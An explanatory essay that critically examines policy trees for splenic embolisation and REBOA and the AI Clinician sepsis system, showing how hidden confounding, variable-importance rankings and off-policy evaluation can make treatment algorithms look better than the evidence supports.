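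The published tree shows little sign of this problem. Each leaf had to hold at least 20 patients in total, not 20 for each treatment. Panossian and colleagues describe a darker leaf as a more confident prescription, but the colour represents the size of the estimated difference between treatments. A leaf could therefore be darker because a few patients happened to survive, which should make a reader more cautious about its prescription.

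### Two worlds with the same records

Even records of thousands of embolised patients could not show whether embolisation was the reason they survived. In a hypothetical group of 200 patients, all arrive with a systolic pressure of 60 and have otherwise identical records. Of the 100 who have embolisation, 18 die, compared with 42 of the 100 who have surgery.

In the first scenario, treatment depended only on which hospital the ambulance happened to reach, so the two groups really are alike, and embolisation lowers the risk of death from 42% to 18%.

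In the second world, the choice of treatment doesn't affect the risk of death. Half of the patients respond to the first fluids, but nobody records which ones. Responders have a 10% risk of death with either treatment, and non-responders have a 50% risk. Doctors send 80 responders and 20 non-responders for embolisation, and the other 20 responders and 80 non-responders for surgery. The expected deaths are 8 + 10 = 18 after embolisation and 2 + 40 = 42 after surgery, the same as in the first world.

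The doubly robust method produces the same estimates in both worlds, 18% with embolisation and 42% with surgery, so the algorithm builds the same tree, which recommends embolisation for everyone. Testing the tree on another 200 patients from the same world would seem to confirm it.

A small change to the second world makes the tree harmful. Suppose embolisation is slightly better for responders, with a 5% risk of death, but much worse for non-responders, with a 70% risk, because it takes too long to arrange. The embolised group still has 4 + 14 = 18 deaths, so the records don't change.

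| Treatment for all 200 patients | Deaths in the first world | Deaths in the second world | Deaths in the harmful version |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the doctors chose | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Embolisation, as the tree recommends | 36 | 60 | 75 |
| Surgery | 84 | 60 | 60 |

In the harmful version, the best policy is to embolise the responders and operate on the others, which would lead to 55 deaths. The guidelines recommend roughly this policy, but the algorithm could not find it because the records don't show who responded.

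### Better practice or healthier patients

Other studies suggest that real hospitals select patients in a similar way. *Unstable Hemodynamics is not Always Predictive of Failed Nonoperative Management* (Liao, Kuo and colleagues, 2020) reports on 44 patients with splenic injuries and low blood pressure. Of the 29 who had embolisation, 89.7% had responded to resuscitation, compared with 33.3% of the 15 who had surgery. If responders had a 10% risk of death and non-responders a 50% risk, as in the invented example, mortality would be 14% after embolisation and 37% after surgery even if the treatments were equally good.

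A patient also has to live long enough to reach the angiography suite for embolisation. Panossian and colleagues classified treatments by procedure codes and excluded patients who died in the emergency department. Someone who left the department alive but died on the way to a procedure would presumably count as having had observation. This would make observation look worse and both procedures look better.

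The difference in mortality between the two procedures has shrunk or disappeared in studies that adjusted for the patients' condition. In *Comparative effectiveness of angioembolization versus open surgery*, Suzuki, Shiraishi and colleagues (2024) found a mortality of 5.8% after embolisation and 11.9% after surgery in a Japanese registry. When they compared 377 pairs of similar patients, mortality was 11.6% after embolisation and 11.2% after surgery. A further adjustment favoured embolisation, with a relative risk of 0.64, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.38 to 1.09, so the result was compatible with no benefit. Suzuki and colleagues warn that unmeasured differences and survivorship bias may remain. Most of their patients were also in better condition than those in the first splenic tree.

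Panossian and colleagues compare their results with those of *Emergency Management of Blunt Splenic Injury in Hypotensive Patients* (Guinto, Greenberg and Ahmed, 2020), which studied 996 patients who had splenectomy and 56 who had embolisation. They give the earlier study's mortality as 29.7% for embolisation and 18% for splenectomy. These figures are probably swapped, because no whole number of deaths among 56 patients gives 29.7%, whereas 296 deaths among 996 patients does, and 10 among 56 gives 18%. If so, embolised patients also died less often in the earlier study, but the choice of procedure made no significant difference after adjustment for age, severity of injury, time to the procedure and other factors.

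Some evidence also supports the better-practice explanation. *Splenic Artery Embolisation for Splenic Injury in Haemodynamically Unstable Patients* (Brown, Lokuhetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a Melbourne hospital with a round-the-clock radiology service that embolised 126 unstable patients, of whom only 4% died within 30 days. This suggests that the guidelines may be too restrictive for hospitals that can arrange embolisation quickly. But the team counted patients as unstable if their systolic pressure was below 90 or their shock index was 1 or more, which includes many people less ill than those with a pressure below 70. The median wait for embolisation was 219 minutes, so most of these patients were stable enough to wait for hours. Only eight unstable patients had splenectomy first, and none of them died, so there was hardly any comparison group.

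On this evidence, selection probably explains a good part of the tree's predicted benefit. Embolisation may still be better for some patients who now have surgery, but the splenic records can't show which ones.

### What the database left out

Panossian and colleagues are open about the gaps in their data. They had no information on several things that could have affected both treatment and survival:

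| Missing information | Why it could matter |
|---|---|
| Contrast leaking from a vessel on a CT scan | It indicates active bleeding and gives the radiologist a target |
| Blood in the abdominal cavity | It gives some idea of how much the patient has already lost |
| A pseudoaneurysm (a bulge where an artery wall has torn) or an abnormal link between an artery and a vein | Both are injuries that embolisation may treat |
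| A detailed timeline of deterioration and treatment | It would show who was getting worse, how fast, and what doctors had already tried |
| Repeated measurements | The database had systolic pressure only at arrival, so it could not show a response to fluids |

These are among the factors doctors use to choose between the treatments. PHSA's *spleen summary of recommendations*, a guideline from British Columbia, allows emergency embolisation for unstable patients if they have responded to resuscitation, a CT scan shows active leakage, and radiologists are immediately available. The tree had no data on the response to resuscitation or the scan finding.

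The database also did not record deaths after discharge or delayed rupture of the spleen. It covered hospitals with different resources and habits, which could also bias the comparison. If hospitals with good radiology services also have better intensive care, their embolised patients may survive more often for reasons unrelated to embolisation.

Gennatas and colleagues went back and extracted the breathing-tube variable missing from their intensive-care data. That would be harder here because the trauma database is de-identified and the clinical notes are spread across hundreds of hospitals.

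### One patient and the rule

People often advise clinicians to use software like this alongside their own knowledge of the patient, and this is good advice for treating an individual patient. Suppose a woman arrives with a blood pressure of 62 and a shock index of 1.4, and the tree recommends embolisation. After two units of blood, her pressure is still 62. A surgeon who has read the tree knows that it doesn't account for her lack of response to the transfusion, and so has a good reason to operate.

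But the surgeon can't use the same knowledge to judge whether the rule is right in general. For that, she would need to know how many of the 21 embolised patients in the leaf had responded to fluids, and how patients like this woman would have fared with each treatment. If 19 of the 21 had responded, their low mortality is very weak evidence about this woman's chances. The surgeon may suspect this, but she can't confirm it from the tree or from her own experience of other patients.

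Her decision to operate could also be wrong. Liao and colleagues report that embolisation succeeded in three of 13 patients who did not respond to resuscitation. Embolisation might be better for more such patients than surgeons now think, and a surgeon who overrides the tree whenever it contradicts the guideline will never find out whether it is.

If the surgeon follows the tree only when the patient has responded to fluids, she is mostly doing what the guidelines already allow. The tree adds something only when she follows it against a guideline recommendation for surgery, and its evidence is least reliable in those cases.

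A likely source of the bias is clinical knowledge that doctors used but did not record. The more this knowledge helped them pick the right patients for embolisation, the more misleading the records became for an algorithm that lacked it.

### Testing how strong the hidden difference must be

Investigators can do more than warn that hidden confounding is possible. A sensitivity analysis asks how strong an unrecorded difference would have to be to explain the result. Suppose that embolisation and surgery are equally good, and that non-responders are R times as likely to die as responders. The apparent ratio of deaths after surgery to deaths after embolisation is then

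(1 + (R − 1) × share of non-responders in the surgery group) ÷ (1 + (R − 1) × share of non-responders in the embolisation group).

In the second invented world, R is 5 and the shares are 80% and 20%, which gives 4.2 ÷ 1.8, or 2.33, the same as 42% ÷ 18%.

The first splenic tree predicts that mortality would roughly halve compared with past practice. That prediction is for a whole policy, but a simple comparison in which surgery appears to have twice the mortality of embolisation gives a sense of scale. The first row below uses the shares from Liao and colleagues, and the other rows are invented.

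| Non-responders in the surgery group | Non-responders in the embolisation group | How many times as likely non-responders must be to die |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 10% | 3.2 |
| 60% | 20% | 6 |
| 50% | 20% | 11 |
| 40% | 20% | No number is large enough |

With the real shares, non-responders would need to be only about three times as likely to die, which seems quite plausible for people whose bleeding doctors cannot control. But the shock index and transfusion already give some information about stability, so the difference in response might be smaller among patients with the same recorded values, as in the lower rows. In the last row, response to fluids could not explain all of the apparent benefit, however much non-response raised the risk of death.

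Clinicians' knowledge of the missing variables is useful here in a way it was not when the surgeon only read the tree. Trauma surgeons and radiologists could say roughly how often they send non-responders for embolisation, and a hospital with detailed charts could check their estimates. Panossian and colleagues report no such analysis. One would give readers some idea of how fragile the prediction is, though the result would depend on the chosen figures, and several hidden differences could act together.

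A randomised trial would avoid this dependence, and might not need to be very large. Suzuki and colleagues calculate that showing embolisation to be at most two percentage points worse than surgery would take about 10,286 patients per group. The first splenic tree predicts a far bigger difference, from about 36% to 18%. A trial would need only about 90 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, by the standard formula. Recruiting them would be difficult, because surgeons would have to randomise patients for whom the guidelines recommend immediate surgery. A trial limited to patients who had responded to fluids would be easier to run, but it would exclude most of the patients for whom the tree and the guidelines recommend different treatments.

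## A tree for aortic balloon occlusion and the trial that tested the procedure

Resuscitative endovascular balloon occlusion of the aorta (REBOA) is another emergency trauma procedure that has been studied with both a policy tree and a randomised trial. A doctor threads a balloon through an artery in the groin into the aorta, the body's main artery, and inflates it to slow the bleeding below while blood still reaches the heart and brain. The balloon is a temporary measure until someone stops the bleeding properly, and it deprives the lower body of blood while it is inflated.

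### Who would gain from the tree

Bokenkamp and colleagues released their REBOA tree as a preprint in 2024 and published it in a journal in September 2025. They took patients with blunt injuries from the national trauma database who either arrived with a systolic pressure of 90 or below or needed at least four units of red blood cells within four hours. Of these 100,615 patients, 803 had the balloon. Within 24 hours, 47% of the treated patients and 21% of the others had died.

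The treated patients were much more badly hurt than the others, with a median score of 34 versus 21 on an injury scale that runs from 0 to 75. Most of the p-values comparing the two groups are below 0.001, which indicates that the groups differ, but a caption in the paper cites the p-values as evidence that they are very similar.

The team fitted the tree to doubly robust estimates from half of the patients and scored it on the other half, as in the splenic study. Under the tree's recommendations, predicted 24-hour mortality fell from 47% to 29% among patients who had received the balloon and by 0.8 percentage points among those who had not. Bokenkamp and colleagues conclude that doctors may have been overusing REBOA.

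Across the whole cohort, a predicted reduction of 18 percentage points among the 803 treated patients is about 145 fewer deaths, and a reduction of 0.8 points among the 99,812 untreated patients is about 800 fewer. The tree can lower a treated patient's predicted risk only by withholding the balloon, and an untreated patient's only by recommending it, so most of the lives it is predicted to save would come from using the balloon on people who did not get it. No leaf has a predicted reduction of more than 8 points, so an average of 0.8 points means that the tree recommends the balloon for roughly a tenth of all patients or more, while doctors used it on fewer than one in a hundred.

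### The two leaves with the largest benefit

The predicted benefit is largest in leaves 5 and 17, which both recommend the balloon. The coma score uses the same 3-to-15 scale as the intensive-care rules. A pneumothorax is air trapped around a lung.

- Does the patient have a pulse?
  - Yes: can staff obtain a systolic pressure?
    - Yes: no balloon (leaf 19).
    - No: is the coma score below 5?
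      - Yes: balloon (leaf 17).
      - No: no balloon.
  - No: does the patient have a pneumothorax?
    - Yes: three further splits.
    - No: is the coma score below 6?
      - No: no balloon.
      - Yes: is systolic pressure below 68 mmHg?
        - Yes: balloon (leaf 5).
        - No: no balloon.

Patients in leaf 5 are close to death or already in cardiac arrest. Following the tree's recommendation is predicted to lower their 24-hour mortality from 95.9% to 87.9%, and that of patients in leaf 17 from 74.0% to 68.5%.

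Bokenkamp and colleagues say that their model aligns with the usual reason for using REBOA, low blood pressure after a blunt injury. That is true of leaves 5 and 17, but the tree recommends no balloon for a patient with a pulse and a systolic pressure of 50, which is also dangerously low. A surgeon who read the tree would notice this more easily than one who read only the summary.

The path to leaf 5 also splits patients with no pulse by whether their systolic pressure is below 68, which is odd because someone whose heart is not pumping should hardly have a pressure of 68 or more. Staff may have taken the two readings at different times, or software may have filled in one of them because it was missing. Either way, the split might partly reflect how the hospital recorded the patient's arrival.

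### Correcting the tree and fitting it again

The team reviewed each tree for "clinical integrity and logic". If they found an inconsistency, such as a variable that nobody would know when deciding whether to use the balloon, they adjusted the dataset and fitted the tree again, until they had one they accepted.

Removing such a variable corrects a real error. Suppose an early tree had split on the total blood a patient received in four hours. As with the transfusion split in the splenic tree, the surgeon would not know the total in time. The total also depends on survival, since a patient who dies after 20 minutes has no time to receive 12 units. The split would look very informative in the records because it partly reveals who lived.

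A reviewer would have to remove four-hour transfusion totals whether the tree used them to recommend the balloon or to advise against it. Reviewers can test other changes by checking that the reason for them doesn't depend on what the tree recommends. If reviewers deleted body mass index only because surgeons found it strange, the algorithm would pick the next best variable, which might be weight. The new tree could look more sensible without any better evidence for its advice. Forcing in a split on pelvic fracture because surgeons expect one would have the same problem.

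Removing the injury score from the tree was justified, because staff calculate it only after they have found all the injuries, so it is not available at the bedside. But the injuries were there before the balloon, and they affected both the choice of treatment and the chance of survival. An analyst could leave the score out of the tree and still use it when estimating the counterfactual outcomes, to make the comparison between treated and untreated patients fairer. Bokenkamp and colleagues appear to have left it out of both steps. The same argument does not apply to transfusion totals, because the balloon itself can change how much blood a patient needs.

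The review left in some variables that date from up to four hours after arrival, which Bokenkamp and colleagues acknowledge might not be available in time for the treatment decision. Their definition of the study population also relies on later information, since a patient who arrives with a pressure of 100 is included only if she later needs four units of blood.

The team does not report how many rounds of review there were, what they changed, or how the rejected trees differed from the final one. If they scored each new tree on the same half of the patients before reviewing it, that half became a less independent test with each round. A log of each change, with its reason and its effect on the recommendations, would let readers judge whether the team had repaired the data or chosen a tree that surgeons liked.

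### Body mass index, oxygen readings and the missing pelvis

The final tree still splits on body mass index (BMI) and pulse oximetry (blood oxygen measured by a clip on the finger), both of which Bokenkamp and colleagues call "seemingly irrelevant". They suggest the splits may be artefacts of the database, which lacks much of what surgeons see at the bedside, or of the method that filled in missing values. They also suggest the variables may matter in ways surgeons have yet to discover.

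The layout of the tree favours the first explanation for pulse oximetry. The leaf numbering shows that both odd variables are among the three further splits for patients with no pulse and a pneumothorax. A pulse oximeter detects blood pulsing through the finger, so it can't give a reliable reading without a pulse. The oxygen values in that branch were probably recorded at another time or filled in by the imputation software. Reading the tree is valuable here because an investigator can see which records to check.

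BMI is harder to interpret. Staff may not have time to weigh someone who is dying, so a filled-in BMI could be a sign of how quickly the patient died, much as the filled-in oxygen ratio was a sign of a breathing tube in the intensive-care data. Body size might also affect how hard it is to reach the artery. Or the split could be due to chance, since the training half had only about 400 balloon patients. The tree would look the same in all three cases. Telling them apart would require counting the missing values, refitting the tree on resampled patients, and checking whether the pattern appears in another database.

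Surgeons were also surprised that the tree has no split on pelvic fracture, an injury they often associate with REBOA. Of the patients who received REBOA, 36% had a pelvic fracture, compared with 9% of the others. A policy tree splits on variables that change which treatment looks better, and a variable can strongly affect survival, or doctors' decisions, without doing that. The algorithm's choice of variables therefore does not show how much each one influences the outcome, although Bokenkamp and colleagues suggest that it does. The database also does not record how high in the aorta the doctor placed the balloon. If a low balloon helps patients with pelvic bleeding and a high one harms them, the two effects could cancel out in the records.

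Readers can explain any tree this way a little too easily, by counting familiar splits as support for the model and treating unfamiliar ones as either faults in the data or discoveries. Only evidence from outside the tree can show that one of these explanations is wrong.

### The UK-REBOA trial

Such evidence on the procedure already existed when the tree appeared, although Bokenkamp and colleagues do not cite it. *Emergency Department Resuscitative Endovascular Balloon Occlusion of the Aorta (REBOA) in Trauma* (Jansen, Hudson and colleagues, 2023) reports the first randomised trial of REBOA for bleeding trauma patients. The trial ran at 16 major UK trauma centres between October 2017 and March 2022. Patients were eligible if the doctor leading the trauma team suspected life-threatening bleeding in the torso and thought REBOA might help. A website then randomly assigned them to standard care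 alone or standard care plus REBOA.

| Deaths within | With REBOA | Standard care alone | Odds ratio (95% credible interval) | Probability that REBOA raised the odds of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 11 of 46 (24%) | 2 of 44 (5%) | 4.25 (1.33 to 15.99) | 99.3% |
| 24 hours | 17 of 46 (37%) | 10 of 44 (23%) | 1.85 (0.79 to 4.46) | 91.8% |
| 90 days | 25 of 46 (54%) | 18 of 43 (42%) | 1.58 (0.72 to 3.52) | 86.9% |

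An odds ratio above 1 means higher odds of death with REBOA. The trial used a Bayesian analysis, which combined a starting assumption about the likely effect with the results to give a probability of harm. Jansen and colleagues put the probability that REBOA produced a worthwhile reduction in deaths within 90 days, the main measure, at 3.7%. *The UK resuscitative endovascular balloon occlusion of the aorta in trauma patients* (Jansen, Hudson and colleagues, 2024) also reports an analysis that started from a more optimistic assumption, drawn from experts, and still gave an 81% probability of harm.

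The result is far from certain. The team had planned to enroll 120 patients but stopped early because an interim analysis of 80 put the probability of harm at 90.1%, just over the 90% limit. With all the patients included, the probability fell to 86.9%. The REBOA group also arrived in worse condition, with a median systolic pressure of 84 compared with 99. Adjusting for such differences left the odds ratio above 1, at 1.80, but widened the interval to 0.59–5.59.

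*The end of balloons?*, a commentary on the trial, argues that the trial's limitations may have influenced the outcome and that REBOA still has a future. Its authors disclose that they have worked on REBOA in cardiac arrest for years. *Impact of Resuscitative Endovascular Balloon Occlusion of the Aorta on In-Hospital and Short-Term Mortality*, a meta-analysis of observational studies, found no significant reduction in deaths among trauma patients and describes this as consistent with the trial. But its odds ratio was 0.57, with an interval from 0.20 to 1.61, a range that includes both a large benefit and harm.

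### What the trial adds to the tree

Most of the trial's patients would probably have ended up in leaf 19, where the tree recommends no balloon. At least three-quarters of those with a recorded blood pressure on arrival had a systolic pressure of 58 or more, and only eight patients were receiving CPR. So for most of its patients, the trial compared the tree's advice with using the balloon. The results slightly favour the tree's advice, which is mild support for leaf 19, but they equally support a much simpler policy of never using the balloon in the emergency department.

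The trial provides little evidence about leaves 5 and 17, because few of its patients could have belonged there and Jansen and colleagues did not report results for such groups. A surgeon could fully accept the trial's results and still think that the balloon helps people who arrive without a pulse. But the trial weakens the case for assuming so, because delay is a likely reason for the early deaths. Among patients who had an operation or other procedure to control the bleeding, the median wait was 83 minutes in the REBOA group and 64 minutes in the other group. Reaching an artery is also especially difficult in profound shock.

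The trial also shows that a balloon may be recommended but never used. Of the 46 patients assigned to REBOA, 19 had the balloon inflated. Another 17 improved before they needed it, two deteriorated too quickly, and doctors tried but failed to reach the artery in the other eight. The trauma database identifies treated patients by procedure codes, so it would presumably list most of the 27 patients whose balloons were not inflated as having had no balloon.

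The 2024 report gives enough figures to sort the trial's patients both ways. Two patients assigned to standard care also had a balloon, so 21 patients had one in all.

| How patients are sorted | Died within 24 hours | Died within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| By random assignment | 37% with REBOA, 23% without | 54% with REBOA, 42% without |
| By whether the balloon was inflated | 38% with REBOA, 28% without | 67% with REBOA, 43% without |

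Sorting patients by actual treatment narrows the gap at 24 hours from 14 points to about 11, but doubles it at 90 days from 12 points to 24. The numbers are small, but two opposite biases could explain these changes. As in the splenic records, the untreated group includes patients who die before the procedure, which makes REBOA look better, but it also includes patients who recover without it, which makes REBOA look worse. The tree's estimates come from records sorted by actual treatment, and its splits do not show which bias is stronger in a given leaf.

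A direct test of the tree's recommendations would randomise patients within the leaves that recommend the balloon. Whether surgeons do better when they can see the tree is a separate question. If the predicted benefits are right, a trial would need about 180 patients per group, by the standard sample-size formula, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference in leaf 5, and more than 1,000 per group in leaf 17. The UK trial took over four years to enrol 90 patients from a much broader population.

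## The AI Clinician for sepsis and the use of variable importance

The AI Clinician, a system that recommends drug doses for sepsis, has no splits that a clinician could read and object to, as a surgeon can with the REBOA tree. Its developers ranked the variables that best predicted its advice and concluded from the ranking that the advice was clinically sensible. Later sepsis projects have repeated this check, although a ranking leaves out most of what a clinician would need to judge a dose.

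### How the system chooses a dose

Sepsis often lowers blood pressure. As *Artificial intelligence in health care* explains, doctors have traditionally given intravenous fluids first and added vasopressors if the pressure stayed low, aiming to keep mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) above 65 mmHg. The right balance between the two is still disputed. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) tried to learn it from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. Gennatas and colleagues found the miscoded coma scores in an earlier version of the same database.

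They built the system in four steps:

1. They cut up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour blocks, and described each block by 48 variables such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results.
2. A clustering algorithm sorted the blocks into 750 groups with similar readings, called states.
3. They divided the doses of each treatment into five levels, from none to high, which makes 25 combinations. For each state and combination, they counted how often patients moved on to each other state, to discharge or to death, and left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times.
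4. A reinforcement learning algorithm searched for the combination in each state with the best long-run result, counting +100 for a patient who survived 90 days and −100 for one who died.

The finished policy is a table with 750 rows, one for each patient state. For a new patient, the software finds the state whose average readings are closest to the patient's and looks up the doses in its row. A clinician could read any row, but would find it hard to picture the patients it covers, because each state is defined by the averages of dozens of variables.

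On the whole, the system recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. In a second database of 79,073 admissions to 128 American hospitals, doctors gave vasopressors 17% of the time, while the system would have recommended them 30% of the time.

To find out what the policy relied on, Komorowski and colleagues trained random forests to predict from a patient's variables whether doctors had given each treatment and whether the AI Clinician would have recommended it. They ranked the variables by their importance to the forests and took the ranking as confirmation that the system's decisions were interpretable and relied mainly on "sensible clinical and biological parameters".

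### Computing a ranking

*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses permutation importance, one of several ways to score a variable's importance, to apply the same check to a newer policy. Permutation importance measures how much worse a model's predictions become when one variable's values are randomly shuffled among the patients.

Suppose software recommends a vasopressor if mean blood pressure is below 65, or if lactate is 4 or more. (Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen.) A random forest has learned to imitate this rule perfectly. The table shows six invented patients before and after we shuffle their blood pressures.

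| Patient | Mean pressure (mmHg) | Lactate (mmol/L) | Software's advice | Shuffled pressure | Forest's prediction after the shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 55 | 5 | Vasopressor | 80 | Vasopressor |
| Jonas | 58 | 2 | Vasopressor | 72 | None (wrong) |
| Kira | 60 | 1 | Vasopressor | 58 | Vasopressor |
| Leo | 72 | 6 | Vasopressor | 55 | Vasopressor |
| Maya | 80 | 2 | None | 60 | Vasopressor (wrong) |
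| Nils | 85 | 1 | None | 85 | None |

The forest now gets two of the six wrong, so its accuracy has fallen by 33 percentage points. The average fall over all possible shuffles of blood pressure is also 33 points. Shuffling lactate lowers accuracy by 22 points on average, and shuffling body temperature, which the rule doesn't use, has no effect. Blood pressure ranks first, lactate second and temperature third, an order most doctors would find reasonable.

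A prediction counts as "wrong" here only if it differs from the software's advice. The calculation doesn't use whether the six patients survived, so it can't show that relying on blood pressure helps anyone.

### Opposite advice with the same ranking

A reversed policy would withhold vasopressors from Ines, Jonas, Kira and Leo and give them to Maya and Nils, whose blood pressure is fine. Any shuffle that changes the original policy's recommendation for a patient also changes the reversed policy's. Accuracy therefore falls by the same amounts, and the scores are again 33, 22 and 0. The two policies rank the variables identically, even though they make opposite recommendations for every patient and the reversed one would be dangerous.

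A ranking also leaves out thresholds and interactions. Blood pressure could rank first both for a policy that starts vasopressors when pressure falls below 65 and for one that starts them only when it falls below 50. In the example, lactate changes the advice only for patients whose pressure is 65 or higher, but its 22 points are an average over all six patients.

The AI Clinician's ranking omitted the dose as well. Its forests predicted whether to give a drug "regardless of the dose", according to a caption quoted in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a critique of the system by Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019). If one policy recommended the lowest level of vasopressor (at most 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute) and another the highest (above 0.45) for the same patients, the forests would receive the same data from both.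 The 2026 study avoids this by having its forests predict the dose level, and also maps the doses separately for more and less severely ill patients.

An importance ranking can mislead when it doesn't show whether a variable raises or lowers the recommended dose. In *Deep reinforcement learning extracts the optimal sepsis treatment policy from treatment records*, Choi, Oh and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to choose the same two treatments. Age and blood urea nitrogen, which rises when the kidneys fail, ranked among the most important variables for vasopressors. A doctor might take this to mean that the network is cautious, because vasopressors need care in older patients with poor kidney function, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge. But their separate plots of dose show that the network recommends more vasopressor as age and blood urea nitrogen rise, while doctors did not increase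 the dose in the same way.

Choi and colleagues cite research suggesting that older patients may benefit from higher blood pressure, so the network could be right. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021), which also ranks variables by permutation, is more careful about a similar difference between its policy and doctors' practice. It points out that the difference doesn't imply doctors are acting suboptimally.

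### Identical advice with different rankings

The ranking can also change while the advice stays the same. Suppose the six patients' records also include systolic pressure, which is low in the same three patients as mean pressure. The software could use either measurement or both to detect low pressure, and its advice for all six would not change.

| How the software detects low pressure | Importance of mean pressure | Importance of systolic pressure | Importance of lactate |
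|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pressure only | 33 | 0 | 22 |
| Systolic pressure only | 0 | 33 | 22 |
| Either one is low | 17 | 17 | 22 |

With the third version, shuffling mean pressure alone does not change the output for Ines, Jonas or Kira, because their systolic pressure is still low. Each pressure therefore scores less than lactate, and a reader of the ranking would conclude that the software relies mostly on lactate. Shuffling the two pressures together restores the 33 points, but an analyst has to think to do this. Shuffling correlated variables separately can also create impossible patients, such as one with a mean pressure of 85 and a systolic pressure of 80.

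Intensive-care data contain many overlapping variables. Choi and colleagues used systolic, diastolic and mean blood pressure, along with the SOFA score, a measure of organ failure that depends partly on blood pressure.

Rankings can also vary between training runs. Carey, McInerney and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Reinforcement Learning for Maternal Sepsis Treatment*, asked whether an existing sepsis model was safe for pregnant patients. They worried that it might rely heavily on variables with a different normal range in pregnancy, such as white blood cell count. They trained ten copies of the model and ranked the variables in each by importance. The scores varied so much that many variables could have swapped ranks, and the researchers concluded that the method was not a useful evaluation tool here.

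In their conclusion, Carey and colleagues still mention that "no risky features" ranked highly, as part of their case that the model treats pregnant and other patients consistently. If the ranking was too unstable to use, that shouldn't count as evidence. Their comparison of doses is better evidence. The model recommended similar amounts of vasopressor for 74 pregnant patients and 370 others of similar age, though they consider the groups too small for a strong conclusion. Comparing the doses that the ten copies of the model recommended for the same patients would also have shown whether the policies differed or only the rankings did.

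### Copying a policy into a simpler model

Komorowski and colleagues ranked the importance of variables using random forests as surrogates for the AI Clinician. The AI Clinician matches a patient to one of 750 states, while the forests predict its recommendation without using those states. The ranking therefore describes the AI Clinician only to the extent that the forests agree with it.

A surrogate can have high overall agreement with the policy without having learned when to give a vasopressor. In the second database, the policy recommended no vasopressor about 70% of the time, so a surrogate that always answered "none" would agree with it about 70% of the time. Developers need to report agreement separately for the patients whose treatment is in question.

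In *From Black Box to Bedside* (2025), Lan, Yu and Charles used a more informative surrogate. They trained neural networks to choose sepsis treatments, then distilled them into shallow decision trees that copy the networks' choices. A tree shows directions, thresholds and interactions, and can show doses, so it avoids most of the problems with a ranking. The trees matched the networks' choices at least 99.8% of the time. A shallow tree can match a network that closely only if the network's policy is fairly simple, at least for the patients in the data.

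Lan and colleagues also rewarded the networks for copying doctors' choices during training, which raised the networks' agreement with clinicians from 23% to 91% without lowering the policy's estimated value. Any improvement on the doctors' care would have to come from the remaining 9% or so of decisions. Even if all of the tree's copying errors fell among those decisions, the tree would misrepresent only about one in fifty of them, which is strong evidence of its faithfulness. But the high agreement with doctors is not independent support for the policy, because the networks were trained to agree with them.

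### Scoring a long series of decisions

Komorowski and colleagues relied on off-policy evaluation for their main claim, that the system's choices were on average better than the doctors'. In the second database, which recorded deaths in hospital, the doctors' policy had a median value of 56.9 and the AI Clinician's 84.5. On the scale from −100 to 100, and ignoring a small discount for later outcomes, this is roughly equivalent to cutting mortality from about 22% to 8%. Such a benefit would be extraordinary, since Komorowski and colleagues also note that attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to find new treatments that reduce deaths from sepsis had uniformly failed.

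With a series of decisions, off-policy evaluation takes the ratio of new-policy to past-practice probability for each one and multiplies the ratios together:

weight = ratio for block 1 × ratio for block 2 × … × ratio for the last block.

A patient's weight stays substantial only if the doctors' choices consistently matched the policy's. To avoid weights of zero, Komorowski and colleagues assumed the policy would follow its own recommendation 99% of the time and otherwise pick one of the other 24 combinations. Even so, a single mismatch makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than a match on an equally common dose would.

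If doctors had chosen the recommended combination half the time, independently in each block, only one patient in 16,384 would have matched the recommendations for 14 blocks, about the average length of a record. The Boston test set had 3,417 patients. But the choices are not independent, since a stable patient who needs neither treatment can match the recommendations for days. Such patients may therefore account for much of the estimate.

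Analysts can measure this concentration with the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights.

Ten patients with equal weights have an effective sample size of 10. If one patient has a weight of 91 and the other nine have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is about 1.2, so the estimate is hardly more reliable than a single patient's outcome.

The published intervals may reflect a similar problem. When Komorowski and colleagues resampled the second database 2,000 times, the middle half of the estimates for the AI Clinician ran from 84.3 to 87.7, and the median was 84.5, close to the bottom of that range. In another check, which delayed the laboratory results, the median and the bottom of the range were both 85.1. This could happen if a few heavily weighted records largely determined each estimate, though there may be other explanations.

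### The policy of giving no drugs

For comparison, Komorowski and colleagues also scored a policy of giving no patient any fluids or vasopressors. Jeter and colleagues noticed that, in the published plot, this policy beat the doctors in most of the 500 versions of the model. They argued that this result made no clinical sense and was a sign of a fault in the model or the scoring.

In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that the method discards patients who received either treatment, so it scores the no-drug policy on only the healthiest patients. They argued that the AI Clinician does not benefit from the same bias, because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. They reasoned that if the scoring favoured healthy, untreated patients, the system would have learned to recommend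 no treatment.

This reply doesn't settle the matter, because the bias depends on which patients match the policy, whatever it recommends for the rest. Suppose 80 of 100 patients are stable. Doctors give them no drugs, the policy also recommends none, and four die. The other 20 are very ill. Doctors give them moderate doses, the policy recommends high ones, and ten die. The policy recommends more drugs than the doctors gave, but only the stable patients match it, so its estimated mortality is 5%, compared with 14% for the doctors. The estimate would still be 5% even if high doses would have killed all 20 of the very ill patients.

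The developers limited this risk by restricting the system to choices that doctors had made reasonably often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of past decisions matched the recommendation. In the other 237, almost a third, 5% or fewer did, so there was little evidence for the recommended dose.

The AI Clinician's odd result also appears in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021), which found no significant difference between the estimated values of the doctors' policy and of giving no treatment. A scoring method that can't distinguish ordinary intensive care from giving no fluids or vasopressors only weakly supports a claim that a new policy is better than both.

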